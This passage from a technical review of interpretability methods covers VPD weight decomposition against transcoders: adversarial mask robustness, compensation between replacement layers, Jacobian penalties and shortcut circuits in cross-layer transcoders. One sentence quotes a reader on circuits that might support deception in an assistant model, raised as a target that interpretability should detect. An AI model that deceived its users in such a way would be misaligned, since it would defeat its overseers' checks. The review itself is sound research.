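An experiment on one sentence shows how much the choice of test matters. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the fewest subcomponents that preserve this prediction, adjusting only the subcomponents' importances.

When the search used the importances directly as masks, six subcomponents were enough. They form two plausible pathways. One carries the information that a princess is female to the next word, and the other detects the verb and favours a pronoun. With only these six, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when an adversary chose which of the other subcomponents to keep. A search that included the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, and the adversary could then reduce the probability only to 0.443.

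The small set outperforms the model because it leaves out the parts that favour other words. It shows one way to produce "her" but doesn't explain why the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 instead of 0.895.

A second case can be checked against the original. In the text "< u , v >", the model predicts the closing bracket with probability 0.547. Removing the second layer's attention output subcomponents at that position from the original reduces the probability to 0.015. Removing them from the copy left the probability at about 1 with the importances as masks, but reduced it to 0.021 with adversarial masks. The adversarial choice of masks may have caused part of that fall, but the simpler masks did not reveal the dependence at all.

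The count of 150 may also be too high. A subcomponent can be included even if it matters only when an adversary has removed a contrived selection of other subcomponents. How much such cases should count depends on how robust a decomposition ought to be.

### Stronger adversaries

The decomposition withstands only a limited adversarial search. For each batch of 128 texts, Bushnaq and colleagues started a new adversary and measured the KL divergence from the original after different numbers of steps.

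| Adversary's steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a KL divergence of roughly 8. At 160 steps, the copy therefore does much worse than that model, even though it keeps every subcomponent marked as fully important.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be undesirable. A network in superposition contains many circuits that are inactive on a given input but still contribute a little noise. Suppose 500 inactive subcomponents each add 0.01 to some number in the stream and another 500 each subtract 0.01. Together they cancel out, and random masks typically leave a total of about 0.09. Masks chosen adversarially, to keep the positive contributions and remove the negative ones, produce a total of 5. A decomposition robust to such masks would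 have to count nearly all of these subcomponents as important, and the description would no longer be short.

The researchers want a decomposition to withstand the removals people might actually make. For example, someone erasing a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that matter in biology texts. That selection is unlikely to line up with the noise on some unrelated text. If it did, the edited model would go wrong on that text but not on most others. They admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

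The argument justifies some of the failures in the table, but probably not all of them. To stop the adversary from exploiting noise on individual texts, the researchers made it use the same $r_c$ for every text in the batch. A KL divergence of 25 therefore means that one set of removals ruined the predictions across 128 texts, which looks like the systematic defect the test was meant to find. The adversary could still have fitted its many adjustable values to that particular batch, and applying the same removals to new texts would show whether it had. The researchers consider the decomposition less robust than they would like and expect that it could be made much more robust.

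### What the original weights guarantee

Unlike a transcoder, VPD can't introduce a new kind of layer, because its subcomponents come from the original weights and pass through the original nonlinear functions. A finding about a subcomponent therefore refers to weights that a researcher can edit in the original model. When the researchers changed the protocol, VPD's performance varied much less than that of output-trained transcoders.

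The masked copy differs from the original more than this suggests. The original applies the same weights at every position, but the copy's weights vary because its masks differ from token to token. The copy can also behave in ways the original never does, even though Bushnaq and colleagues describe it as a subset of the original's computations. In the two-layer example, removing the piece of $-1/6$ leaves layer 2 with a slope of $2/3$.

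The importances come from a separate eight-layer transformer. Going by its published dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, roughly 19 times as many as the weights it helps to explain. It reads the original network's activations at every layer and on every token, including later ones, so it can keep or drop a piece of the first layer based on what the original computes in the last layer or on words the original has not yet read. If the only test were the output with unimportant pieces removed, this transformer could select whatever pieces happened to produce the right answer. Requiring other combinations of pieces to work makes that much harder, but the adversarial results in the table show that the requirement holds only approximately.

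VPD's reconstruction losses also compare only final outputs, so VPD is a form of end-to-end training. The losses don't directly require the copy's hidden activations to match the original's, but they still matched fairly well. With random masks, the mean squared error of the hidden activations was 0.41, compared with 0.33 when the researchers trained on that error directly. With the importances as masks, the error was 0.85.

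Agreement between random seeds was less encouraging. Bushnaq and colleagues compared each vector in one run with its closest match in another. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, only slightly higher than the 0.44 for output-trained PLTs and well below the 0.81 for locally trained PLTs. Purely output-trained SAEs also had low agreement between seeds. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, disagreement between seeds isn't evidence of unfaithfulness, but a subcomponent found in one run belongs to only one of many valid ways of dividing the weights.

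A local loss may help narrow the choice. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed single matrices in larger models with a loss that requires the active pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output on the original activations. They also tied each piece to a feature of the residual stream. To test readability, they asked a language model to pick out the one text in five that did not belong with a given piece. On an MLP matrix of Gemma 2 2B, the language model was right 62% of the time for their method and 20%, the chance rate, for VPD. Adding the local loss to VPD made its pieces more readable and less redundant, though still worse than theirs.

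In the four-layer model, by contrast, VPD's subcomponents were about as readable as locally trained transcoder features once Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference in larger models partly to the long path from an internal matrix to the final output. A readable subcomponent isn't necessarily faithful, but their local loss also leaves no errors from earlier layers to cancel, because it measures each matrix against its own output on clean inputs.

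Removing pieces also changes the inputs to the pieces that remain, which can distort any score based on masked outputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, using circuits made of attention heads and the connections between components. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by automated search methods. In 13 to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL score on one set of prompts agreed less often with the full model's answers on another set. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 selected misrankings.

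The method of removing signals also mattered. On a task about comparing years, Geng and colleagues made circuits by swapping some components of a known circuit for others outside it. The score favoured the worse circuit in 4% of pairs when they replaced the removed signals with signals from another prompt, and in 53% when they replaced them with zeros. VPD's masks also scale contributions towards zero. VPD tests many combinations of removals instead of one, which should make it less dependent on any single altered context, but Geng and colleagues did not test it.

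VPD also relies on different tokens needing different subcomponents. A reader of Bushnaq and colleagues' online post announcing the method objected that the most important circuits, such as those that would support deception in a model trained to act as an assistant, may be useful on very many tokens. VPD can find a mechanism that is nearly always active. In the four-layer model, one pair of subcomponents directs attention to recent tokens, and both have nonzero importance on at least 96% of tokens. But a commenter on the same post acknowledged that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if all were active on every token.

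## An experiment that measured the cost

If a transcoder has learned to cancel other transcoders' errors, it should perform well only when those errors arise as they did in training. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by training transcoders under one protocol and running them under the others. Their results also give an estimate of how much performance a faithful replacement loses.

The researchers used the four-layer language model that VPD decomposed. They trained PLTs and CLTs to minimise the KL divergence between the copy's output and the original's, which VPD's reconstruction losses also measure. The transcoders used BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations in a batch, so that each layer averages $k$ active features per token. They set $k$ to 8, 16 or 32. They trained some sets of four transcoders jointly on clean inputs and others jointly with errors propagating. They also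 trained PLTs one layer at a time, with the rest of the model intact. They then tested every set under all three protocols.

The table gives the rise in next-token loss, δ. A dash marks a combination for which they state no number.

| Replacement | Tested with errors propagating | Tested on clean inputs | Tested one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLTs trained with errors propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 | – |
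| PLTs trained together on clean inputs | 2.9–3.5 | 0.18 at best | – |
| PLTs trained one layer at a time | 0.56–0.99 | 0.56–0.99 | 0.13–0.19 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

For the PLTs trained one layer at a time, only one range is reported with all four in place, without specifying the joint protocol, so the table shows it under both joint protocols. VPD's range covers all three protocols.

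Jointly trained PLTs did well under their own protocol and failed under the other. The original model has a perplexity of about 15. A δ of 0.18 raises that to about 18, while a δ of 3.5 raises it to about 500. CLTs showed the same pattern, and Bushnaq and colleagues report that matched and mismatched tests differed by a factor of 3 to 20. VPD never failed badly, but it never had the best score on any test, except perhaps the error-propagating one, where its lowest figure equals that of the best PLTs.

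### The price at one setting

With 16 active features per layer, the PLTs trained and tested on clean inputs had a δ of 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this difference of 0.19 nats to faithfulness. The original model reached the PLT copy's loss after about 12% of its training and the VPD copy's loss before 8% of its training.

The VPD figure, a δ of 0.32 to 0.42, is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. Masking all 24 matrices, in attention as well as the MLPs, while keeping every subcomponent with an importance above zero gave a δ of only 0.23. The protocol test keeps subcomponents by the same rule but replaces only the MLPs, which should normally do less damage. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The two measurements may have used different text or settings. If they didn't, removing pieces of the attention matrices must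 partly offset the damage from removing pieces of the MLPs. If the lower figure is right, VPD matches the PLTs at this setting, with no loss of performance.

Comparing PLTs with each other avoids the differences between PLTs and VPD. PLTs trained one layer at a time could not learn to cancel errors from other replacements, and their best δ with all four in place was 0.56. The best jointly trained PLTs reached 0.18 on clean inputs and 0.32 with errors propagating. Training one layer at a time therefore raises δ by about 0.24 to 0.38 nats, depending on the protocol, if the best figures all come from the same $k$. This is more than the difference between the PLTs and VPD. On clean inputs, compensation probably accounts for most of the increase, because every PLT receives the same kind of input as in training. With errors propagating, PLTs trained one layer at a time also perform worse because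 their inputs are unfamiliar, so the gap overstates the benefit of compensation.

### Why VPD's earlier lead disappears

The main text of the paper reports a different ranking, from a comparison of VPD with PLTs and CLTs trained locally, using squared error at each layer. With all four MLPs replaced, VPD had a lower δ than both at every level of sparsity, under all three ways of counting active parts. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is "somewhat unfair", because VPD was trained on the model's output and the transcoders were not. In the post announcing the paper, they say only that VPD compares "somewhat favourably" with transcoders.

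Training on the output lets each transcoder move its errors to where they do less harm. Transcoders trained jointly this way can also cancel one another's errors. PLTs trained on the output one layer at a time get only the first benefit, and with all four in place, their δ of 0.56 to 0.99 is still worse than VPD's. Only the jointly trained PLTs beat VPD, which supports the researchers' view that compensation produced the winning scores.

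Training also reversed the ranking for the pruned neurons in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Before the paper added its trained linear correction, the neurons of Gemma 3 4B did worse than transcoders on both KL divergence and reconstruction. Their FVU was above 1, so always returning the average activation would have been more accurate. Comparing outputs therefore favours whichever method has trained on them, and the ranking can change even when neither method describes the MLP any better or worse than before.

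### Compensation or unfamiliar inputs

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude from the mismatched scores that a PLT trained with errors propagating learns to account for the MLP's computation and the earlier PLTs' errors together. But unfamiliar inputs could also lower these scores.

The single-layer test gives the best evidence for compensation. In that test, PLTs trained one layer at a time did better than PLTs trained together on clean inputs. Unfamiliar inputs can't explain this difference, because both kinds read clean inputs in training and in the test. The paper reports this ranking but gives no number for the jointly trained sets, which would be the most useful number for measuring compensation.

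The kind of compensation in the two-layer example can't by itself explain the collapse under the wrong joint protocol. In that example, each compensating slope came closer to the right output than the faithful slope did, even under the joint protocol it had not trained for, because the layer 1 replacement always fell short by $0.2x$ and some correction was better than none. But in the experiment, PLTs trained on clean inputs had a δ of 2.9 to 3.5 with errors propagating, several times worse than PLTs that had learned no correction (assuming the range of 0.56 to 0.99 covers this protocol).

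The jointly trained PLTs may individually make much larger errors. Their loss depends only on the final output, so it doesn't require each PLT to stay close to its own MLP. One PLT can add a large error to the residual stream if another removes it. These contributions cancel under the protocol used in training, but no longer do under a different one.

Unfamiliar inputs probably make this worse. They are unlikely to be the only cause, because PLTs trained one layer at a time also receive unfamiliar inputs when errors propagate, and they lose far less. But if those PLTs make smaller errors, their altered inputs are also closer to the training data. Large errors that cancel only at the end would give the layers in between much less familiar inputs. The two causes would then reinforce each other, and the figure of 2.9 to 3.5 can't be divided between them.

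### What VPD's stability shows

Bushnaq and colleagues attribute VPD's steady scores partly to its use of the original weights and partly to its training, which masks random subsets of the subcomponents in random subsets of the matrices. They say this covers patterns "resembling both error-propagating and clean-input replacement". VPD's training therefore included conditions similar to those in every test, while each set of transcoders was trained under the conditions of only one.

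Varied training can produce stable scores without faithfulness. In the two-layer example, suppose that layer 2 trains on an equal mix of the three protocols. Its squared error for slope $v$, in units of $x^2$, is then proportional to

$$(2v-1)^2 + (2v-1.2)^2 + (1.8v-1.2)^2 ,$$

where the terms belong to the single-layer, clean-input and error-propagating protocols in that order. The minimum is at $v \approx 0.58$, which is still too steep. The table compares this slope with the faithful one.

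| Replacement of layer 2 | Single-layer | Clean-input | Error-propagating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful (slope 0.5) | $3x$ | $2.8x$ | $2.7x$ |
| Trained on a mix (slope 0.58) | $3.17x$ | $2.97x$ | $2.85x$ |

The largest error is $0.17x$ for the slope trained on the mix and $0.3x$ for the faithful slope. The errors of the slope trained on the mix also vary less from one protocol to another, so a researcher who used stable scores as a test of faithfulness would choose it over the faithful slope.

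VPD's single-layer score is also surprisingly high. For small errors, the loss rises roughly with the square of the error, so four unrelated errors should raise it about four times as much as the average single error. The PLTs trained one layer at a time fit this prediction well. Four times their single-layer range of 0.13 to 0.19 is 0.52 to 0.76, and the observed range with all four layers replaced was 0.56 to 0.99. The excess may come from errors growing as they propagate. By contrast, VPD's δ was at least 0.32 with one MLP replaced and at most 0.42 with all four, a ratio of no more than 1.3.

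A faithful replacement with some error in every layer should therefore do much better in the single-layer test than in the joint ones. VPD's nearly equal scores suggest that the pieces it removes from different layers partly cancel, so that removing them all does little more harm than removing those in one layer. Its scores improve little as fewer layers are replaced, whereas Hu and colleagues took steady improvement as a sign of independent adapters. VPD's training is supposed to rule out cancelling pieces by testing many combinations of removals, but tests with stronger adversaries had already shown that it does so only approximately. Cancellation would also explain the discrepancy of 0.23 against 0.32 to 0.42, if it is real. An undescribed difference in how the researchers ran the tests could account for both results, so they are more a reason to examine VPD's errors layer by layer than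 a finding about VPD.

VPD also has an advantage over the transcoders in the error-propagating test. A transcoder's encoder selects which features to activate based on the altered stream, whereas VPD's separate importance network selects subcomponents based on the original model's activations. Bushnaq and colleagues describe no version that uses the copy's activations. If the protocol test works the same way, errors in the copy change the numbers that pass through VPD's subcomponents but not which subcomponents are selected. VPD would then be immune to one of the main ways an unfamiliar input could harm a transcoder, which is by causing it to activate the wrong features.

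### Sparsity, training and size

A comparison at equal sparsity depends on what is counted. VPD uses an average of 205 subcomponents per token across 24 matrices, or between 8 and 9 per matrix. An MLP has two matrices, so this comes to about 17 subcomponents per MLP if they are evenly spread. That is close to the 16 features of the PLTs in the main comparison, but each VPD subcomponent is larger. In this model, a PLT feature has one vector of 768 numbers for reading and another of 768 for writing, while an MLP subcomponent has one vector of 768 and one of 3,072. VPD therefore uses about 2.7 times as many numbers per MLP as the PLTs do, and still has the higher δ. A CLT feature in the first layer is the same size as an MLP subcomponent, because it writes to four layers.

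The researchers also trained VPD on about 13 billion tokens (400,000 steps on batches of 64 texts of 512 tokens), roughly 26 times the 500 million they used for each set of transcoders, according to their training details. More training might improve the transcoders' matched scores and so increase the estimated performance lost for faithfulness. It might also fit the transcoders more closely to their own protocol and make their mismatched scores worse.

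The model in this experiment has only four layers, so later MLPs have few chances to compensate for errors in earlier ones. It has six pairs of an earlier and a later MLP, while a model with 32 layers has 496. In a deeper model, local training leaves more errors uncorrected and joint training has more places to correct them, so the performance gap between the two could be considerably larger. The gap could also be smaller if larger dictionaries make each layer's error small enough that little is left to correct. The experiment covers one model of 67 million parameters, so it provides no evidence either way.

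### Controls that would separate the causes

The most direct control for VPD's varied training would be to train transcoders on a random mix of the three protocols. If their scores were as stable as VPD's at a similar δ, varied training would be enough to explain VPD's stability. If their scores were still unstable, or stable only at a much higher δ, VPD's use of the original weights would explain more of its stability. Stable scores would not make these transcoders faithful, as the slope of 0.58 shows, so researchers would also have to compare each one with the MLP it replaces.

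Swapping layers between training runs would isolate compensation. Suppose a researcher trains two sets of PLTs on clean inputs from different random seeds, training the PLTs within each set together, then combines layers 1 and 2 of one set with layers 3 and 4 of the other. Under the clean-input protocol, every PLT still receives the kind of input it trained on, but the later two now follow PLTs whose errors differ from those of the PLTs they trained with. Any rise in δ would therefore come from corrections fitted to particular PLTs. The test would miss corrections that both runs learn, such as when both sets leave the same rare feature out of layer 1 and add it back in layer 3.

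Cancellation should also be visible in the errors. Under the clean-input protocol, the PLTs' errors add up in the residual stream, apart from their effects on attention and normalisation. If they cancel, the squared length of their sum will be well below the sum of their squared lengths. In the two-layer example, the slope trained on clean inputs gives errors of $-0.2x$ and $0.2x$. The sum of their squares is $0.08x^2$, but the square of their sum is zero. The faithful slope gives errors of $-0.2x$ and 0, so the sum of squares and the square of the sum are both $0.04x^2$. This check needs no new training, and researchers could also apply it to VPD's masked layers.

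Researchers could remove VPD's advantage in choosing subcomponents by computing its importances from the copy's own activations. Alternatively, they could give the transcoders the same advantage by using the original model's activations to decide which features are active and the altered stream to decide how strongly they activate.

### Agreement between random seeds

The earlier cosine similarities between random seeds come from a larger comparison that also covers CLTs and whole VPD subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues used five seeds per method, and $k = 16$ for the transcoders.

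| Parts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| PLT features, trained locally | 0.81 |
| CLT features, trained locally | 0.61 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| PLT features, trained on the output one layer at a time | 0.44 |
| CLT features, trained on the output together with clean inputs | 0.35 |
| VPD subcomponents, both directions at once | 0.28 |

Before training, the average similarity between seeds was about 0.13 for VPD's read and write directions and about 0.01 for its whole subcomponents. Training therefore makes separate runs much more alike, though still far from identical. The low figure for whole subcomponents is partly an effect of the measure, because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions (0.52 × 0.48 ≈ 0.25).

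According to the training details, the output-trained PLTs in this comparison were trained one layer at a time, so they had no other replacements' errors to cancel. The same kind of PLT was also the most robust of the transcoders in the protocol test. The fall in PLT agreement from 0.81 to 0.44 is therefore not evidence of compensation. It must come from output training itself, as the disagreement apparently did for the purely output-trained SAEs of Braun and colleagues. The output-trained CLTs were trained together and agreed even less, but CLTs also agreed less than PLTs under local training, so compensation may not be the reason.

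High agreement between runs doesn't prove faithfulness either. Local training gives every run the same target activations, including some that the network hardly uses, so different runs can agree on features that matter little. The cluster of 593 features described earlier, for an unimportant direction in GPT-2, came from local training. The measure can also overstate agreement, because several features in one run can share the same closest match in the other.

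VPD's small lead over output-trained PLTs means little, because the chance that a vector has a close match depends on its dimension and on the number of candidates, and both differ between the two methods.

### Related tests by other groups

No other group appears to have repeated the three-protocol comparison. Cao and colleagues come closest to an outside test of VPD, but they decomposed one matrix at a time, so each replacement was tested without errors from any others. On Gemma 2 2B, VPD's pieces were highly redundant. In an average pair, both pieces were active on 44% of the tokens where at least one was, compared with 3% for Cao and colleagues' own method. Adding VPD's ablation losses to their method had mixed or negative effects. This is evidence against using those losses to get readable pieces, but it doesn't show whether they prevent compensation between layers. Cao and colleagues'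 VPD runs also may not have finished improving, because they trained on 2 billion tokens, far fewer than Bushnaq and colleagues used for a much smaller model.

A follow-up by a co-author of the VPD paper addresses compute requirements and reproducibility. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the parts of a network that process chosen inputs and leave the rest in one large component. They report reproducible, mechanistically faithful circuits in small language models. If those circuits recur between runs, some of VPD's disagreement between seeds may come from decomposing the whole network at once.

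Evidence from image models suggests that training on clean inputs does not always make performance collapse when errors propagate. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) trained CLTs on the activations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and then ran them with each layer reading the altered stream. Classification accuracy stayed essentially unchanged when the CLTs replaced all 12 MLPs only for the token that summarises the image. Accuracy clearly fell when they also replaced the MLPs for the image patches, with errors accumulating fastest from the early layers. Replacing only the last two MLPs preserved accuracy even when done for every token.

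Those CLTs had never trained with propagated errors, yet they degraded gradually as more of the model was replaced, as did the PLTs trained one layer at a time. This fits the view that joint training on the output made the other transcoders so fragile. The comparison is loose, because accuracy can stay the same while the underlying probabilities change. The summary token could also still draw on patches that the original MLPs had processed, which would have limited the damage.

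## Good scores from a different mechanism

A replacement model can compute its results differently from the original without making any errors on the inputs researchers test. Unlike in compensation, there are no errors to cancel, and researchers can't detect the difference from the replacement's activations or outputs. The clearest cases come from small networks whose mechanism researchers know because they chose the weights themselves.

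### A feature for one repeated input

Olah trained transcoders to imitate a layer that returns the absolute value of each coordinate of its input. Two ReLU neurons per coordinate do this exactly:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the training data, each coordinate was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs recovered the original neurons almost exactly. Olah then made a fraction of the inputs identical, all equal to $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The transcoder now learned an additional feature, which contributes

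$$p\,\text{ReLU}(s\,p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $s$ sets how steeply the feature responds and $b$ sets its threshold. This "datapoint feature" recognises $p$ and writes $p$. It would be correct if the original layer had memorised $p$, but that layer treats $p$ like any other input, one coordinate at a time.

Datapoint features need both repetition and a sparsity penalty, and Olah found that the product of the two determines whether they form. A rough calculation suggests why. The datapoint feature handles $p$ with one active feature instead of the three that the original method needs, which reduces the total penalty by an amount proportional to how often $p$ occurs times the strength of the penalty.

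To represent $p$ more sparsely, the transcoder also has to keep the three ordinary features inactive on it. In Olah's experiment, their encoder vectors had rotated to do this. As an illustration, a feature that computes $x_1 - x_2/2 - x_3/2$ instead of $x_1$ is zero on $p$ and still correct when $x_1$ is positive and the other two coordinates are zero. But on the input $(1, 0.5, 0, \ldots)$, it returns 0.75 instead of 1. The transcoder thus describes one common input more sparsely but becomes less accurate on such combinations.

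### Matching the derivatives

The datapoint feature gives the right output at $p$ but the wrong response to small changes. In the original layer, a change in $x_1$ affects only $y_1$, so the top-left $3 \times 3$ block of the Jacobian at $p$ is the identity matrix. The datapoint feature's Jacobian is $s\,pp^{\top}$, which has $s$ in all nine entries of that block, so a change in $x_1$ also affects $y_2$ and $y_3$. No choice of $s$ fixes this, because one active feature gives a Jacobian of rank one, and the closest rank-one matrix to the $3 \times 3$ identity has a squared error of 2.

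Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians. Computing the full matrices would be very expensive, but a random vector $v$ gives an estimate:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2 = K\,\mathbb{E}_v \lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $K$ is a constant that depends on how one draws $v$. Each term compares how the two layers respond to a small step in one random direction, which is cheap to compute. With this penalty the datapoint feature disappeared, although the ordinary features for the three coordinates remained slightly rotated.

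Olah presents the result as preliminary and describes two limits. The first is that a transcoder can match the derivative artificially. For example, a feature with encoder weight 100, bias −99.9 and decoder weight 0.01 adds only 0.001 to the output at $x = 1$, but it adds 1 to the slope. A penalty based on the size of the feature's contribution would therefore be very small. A penalty closer to a count of active features discourages this more strongly.

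The second limit is that matching the network's Jacobian perfectly may be undesirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian should have one large singular value for the active feature and nine small ones for the neurons' other roles. The small ones are side effects of superposition, and a transcoder that reproduced them would be harder to read without explaining anything more.

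Real transcoders have a related problem. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs in the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues had studied. Larger transcoders reconstruct activations better, but their Jacobians appeared to match the MLPs' less closely. Lindsey and colleagues had also found that transcoders represent addition with "lookup table" features for individual sums, such as 6 + 9, while other work suggests that language models add by transforming a geometric representation of numbers. A larger transcoder has room for more lookup table features, which would explain why reconstruction improves while the Jacobian match gets worse, but they did not test this.

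Their alternative replaces the MLP with a sparse mixture of linear transforms,

$$\sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\,U_t V_t\,x ,$$

where $\phi$ is a sparse activation function, $e_t$ and $b_t$ determine when transform $t$ is active, and the matrix $U_tV_t$ has a rank of 32 to 512 in their best runs. At the same L0, these mixtures matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures also had lower reconstruction errors than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. So a more faithful response doesn't always cost accuracy. But L0 counts a transform of rank 512 as one item, the same as a transcoder feature of rank one, and the researchers found what the transforms do harder to interpret than when they are active.

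### One step in place of two

A CLT has more room than a set of PLTs for a different mechanism, because its early features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the consequence in a hand-built network that computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

for inputs that are each 1 or −1. (XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.) The network has two MLP layers. The first contains four neurons:

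$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The same holds for $g$ and $h$ with $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron,

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. Every value has its own direction in the residual stream.

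The researchers trained PLTs and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the activations perfectly. The second PLT read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and was active only when the answer was true, like the original neuron. With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT had no active features in the second layer. Eight features in its first layer served as a lookup table. Four of them detected the four inputs for which the whole expression is true and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer together.

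In the original model, removing the second layer's neuron or cutting its connection to the first layer makes the answers wrong. The CLT's circuit shows no such connection. More test data could not have exposed the problem, because the CLT had already been given every valid input. The experiment is strong evidence that a perfect reconstruction can leave out a step, but a lookup table is unusually easy to learn with only 16 inputs. A language model has far too many possible inputs for a table to cover, so the question there is how much of the computation a CLT shortens.

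### Why extra decoders cost so little

The paper argues that the usual loss favours such shortcuts. A penalty that counts active features stays the same when an already active feature writes to another layer, but rises by one when a new feature activates there.

Some CLTs also penalise decoder length, but the penalty is based on the length of all a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one. A single feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers has a concatenated length of $\sqrt{N}$, while $N$ separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of $N$. For ten layers, the lengths are about 3.2 and 10.

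Penalties that level off penalize the shortcut even less. For some of its transcoders, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used a penalty proportional to $\tanh(4\,a\,\lVert w \rVert)$, where $a$ is a feature's activation and $w$ its decoder vector. When $a = 1$ and the feature has one decoder vector of length 1, the tanh term is 0.9993. If the same formula were applied to a CLT feature, adding a second vector of the same length would raise this term by less than 0.001, while adding a second such feature would double the total.

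The remedy that the CLT paper considers most promising is to add up the lengths of the decoder vectors separately, so that writing to ten layers incurs a penalty of 10. One reader tried this on CLTs for the language model Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. The reader's penalty also used a tanh, which may explain the result, because doubling the length inside a tanh makes almost no difference once it has levelled off. A penalty that keeps rising would test the remedy more fairly.

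Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This prevents the longest shortcuts and reduces the compute needed for training. However, a CLT could still skip a step within that range, and it would need several features to represent a concept that persists through the whole network.

### Evidence from language models

For GPT-2 small, the researchers trained a CLT and a jointly trained set of PLTs with otherwise matching methods. The PLTs had similar numbers of active features at every layer, while the CLT often had more than three times as many in the first layer as in later ones. For Gemma 2 2B, they traced the model's top prediction on several dozen prompts and added up the positive contributions by layer. With PLTs the total rose steadily with depth, but with a CLT nearly all of it came from the first two layers.

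We would expect both results if CLTs skip steps, but a faithful CLT could produce them too. Representing a persistent concept only once, where it first appears, also moves features towards the start of the network. In the Gemma comparison, different groups trained the CLT and the PLTs, so their training methods may also account for part of the difference.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also reports that, in CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, features that depended more on writing to later layers were less similar to any neuron in the original MLP, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. The paper tentatively suggests that this is a sign of unfaithful cross-layer connections. But a neuron writes only at its own layer, so a feature that copies one should write little to other layers, while a feature that correctly combines neurons from several layers would not resemble any single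 neuron. The correlation is therefore likely whether or not the connections are faithful.

A case study on the MIT software licence shows that the choice of tool can change the conclusion. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. The PLT graph contains one group of features that promotes forms of "sell" and another that promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs, which suggests that the model combines general grammar with memory of the licence. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the present-tense verb features and connects the prediction mostly to features in the first two layers, which suggests that the model recalls the text directly.

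The researchers checked that the verb features were not specific to the licence. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new texts containing lists of verbs, and in none of 20 control texts. Steering them in the negative direction changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in an invented licence. This is good evidence that the features affect verb forms in the original model, but weaker evidence that they help produce "sell" in the real licence, because steering shows the effect of changing a signal, not how much the model normally relies on it. The researchers accept that the CLT could be right about this case and that the PLTs could have added a step that isn't in the original model.

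As a more decisive test, they propose blocking the information that one layer passes to the next. The behaviour should survive if several layers merely reinforce the same concept, but fail if a later layer transforms what an earlier one computed.

### Does faithfulness mean generalising to new inputs?

A reader of the CLT paper argued that faithfulness is about behaviour on inputs outside the training data, and suggested testing the toy network on inputs other than 1 and −1. Lange, the paper's first author, agreed that a faithful replacement should also work on other data but regarded faithfulness as a stronger requirement. Two networks might both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and no input would distinguish them. The reader did not want to argue over definitions and cared about unfaithful circuits only where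 they lead to wrong predictions about new inputs.

The toy network can make the disagreement concrete. The following one-step formula is an illustration and doesn't use the trained CLT's weights:

$$i' = \sum_{s=\pm1}\,\sum_{t=\pm1} \text{ReLU}\big(s(a-b) + t(c-d) - 3\big).$$

It has one neuron for each of the four inputs that make the expression true. For all values of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ between −1 and 1, both $i$ and $i'$ equal $\text{ReLU}(|a-b| + |c-d| - 3)$. The reader's test would therefore find no difference in that range, but a test over a wider range would find one. For example, when $a = b = 1$, $c = 1.5$ and $d = -1.5$, the original gives 1 and the formula gives 0.

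An intervention reveals the difference even on an ordinary input. When $a = c = 1$ and $b = d = -1$, the original and $i'$ both give 1. If a researcher then sets $e$ to 0, the original's answer falls to 0, but $i'$ stays at 1 because it does not depend on $e$.

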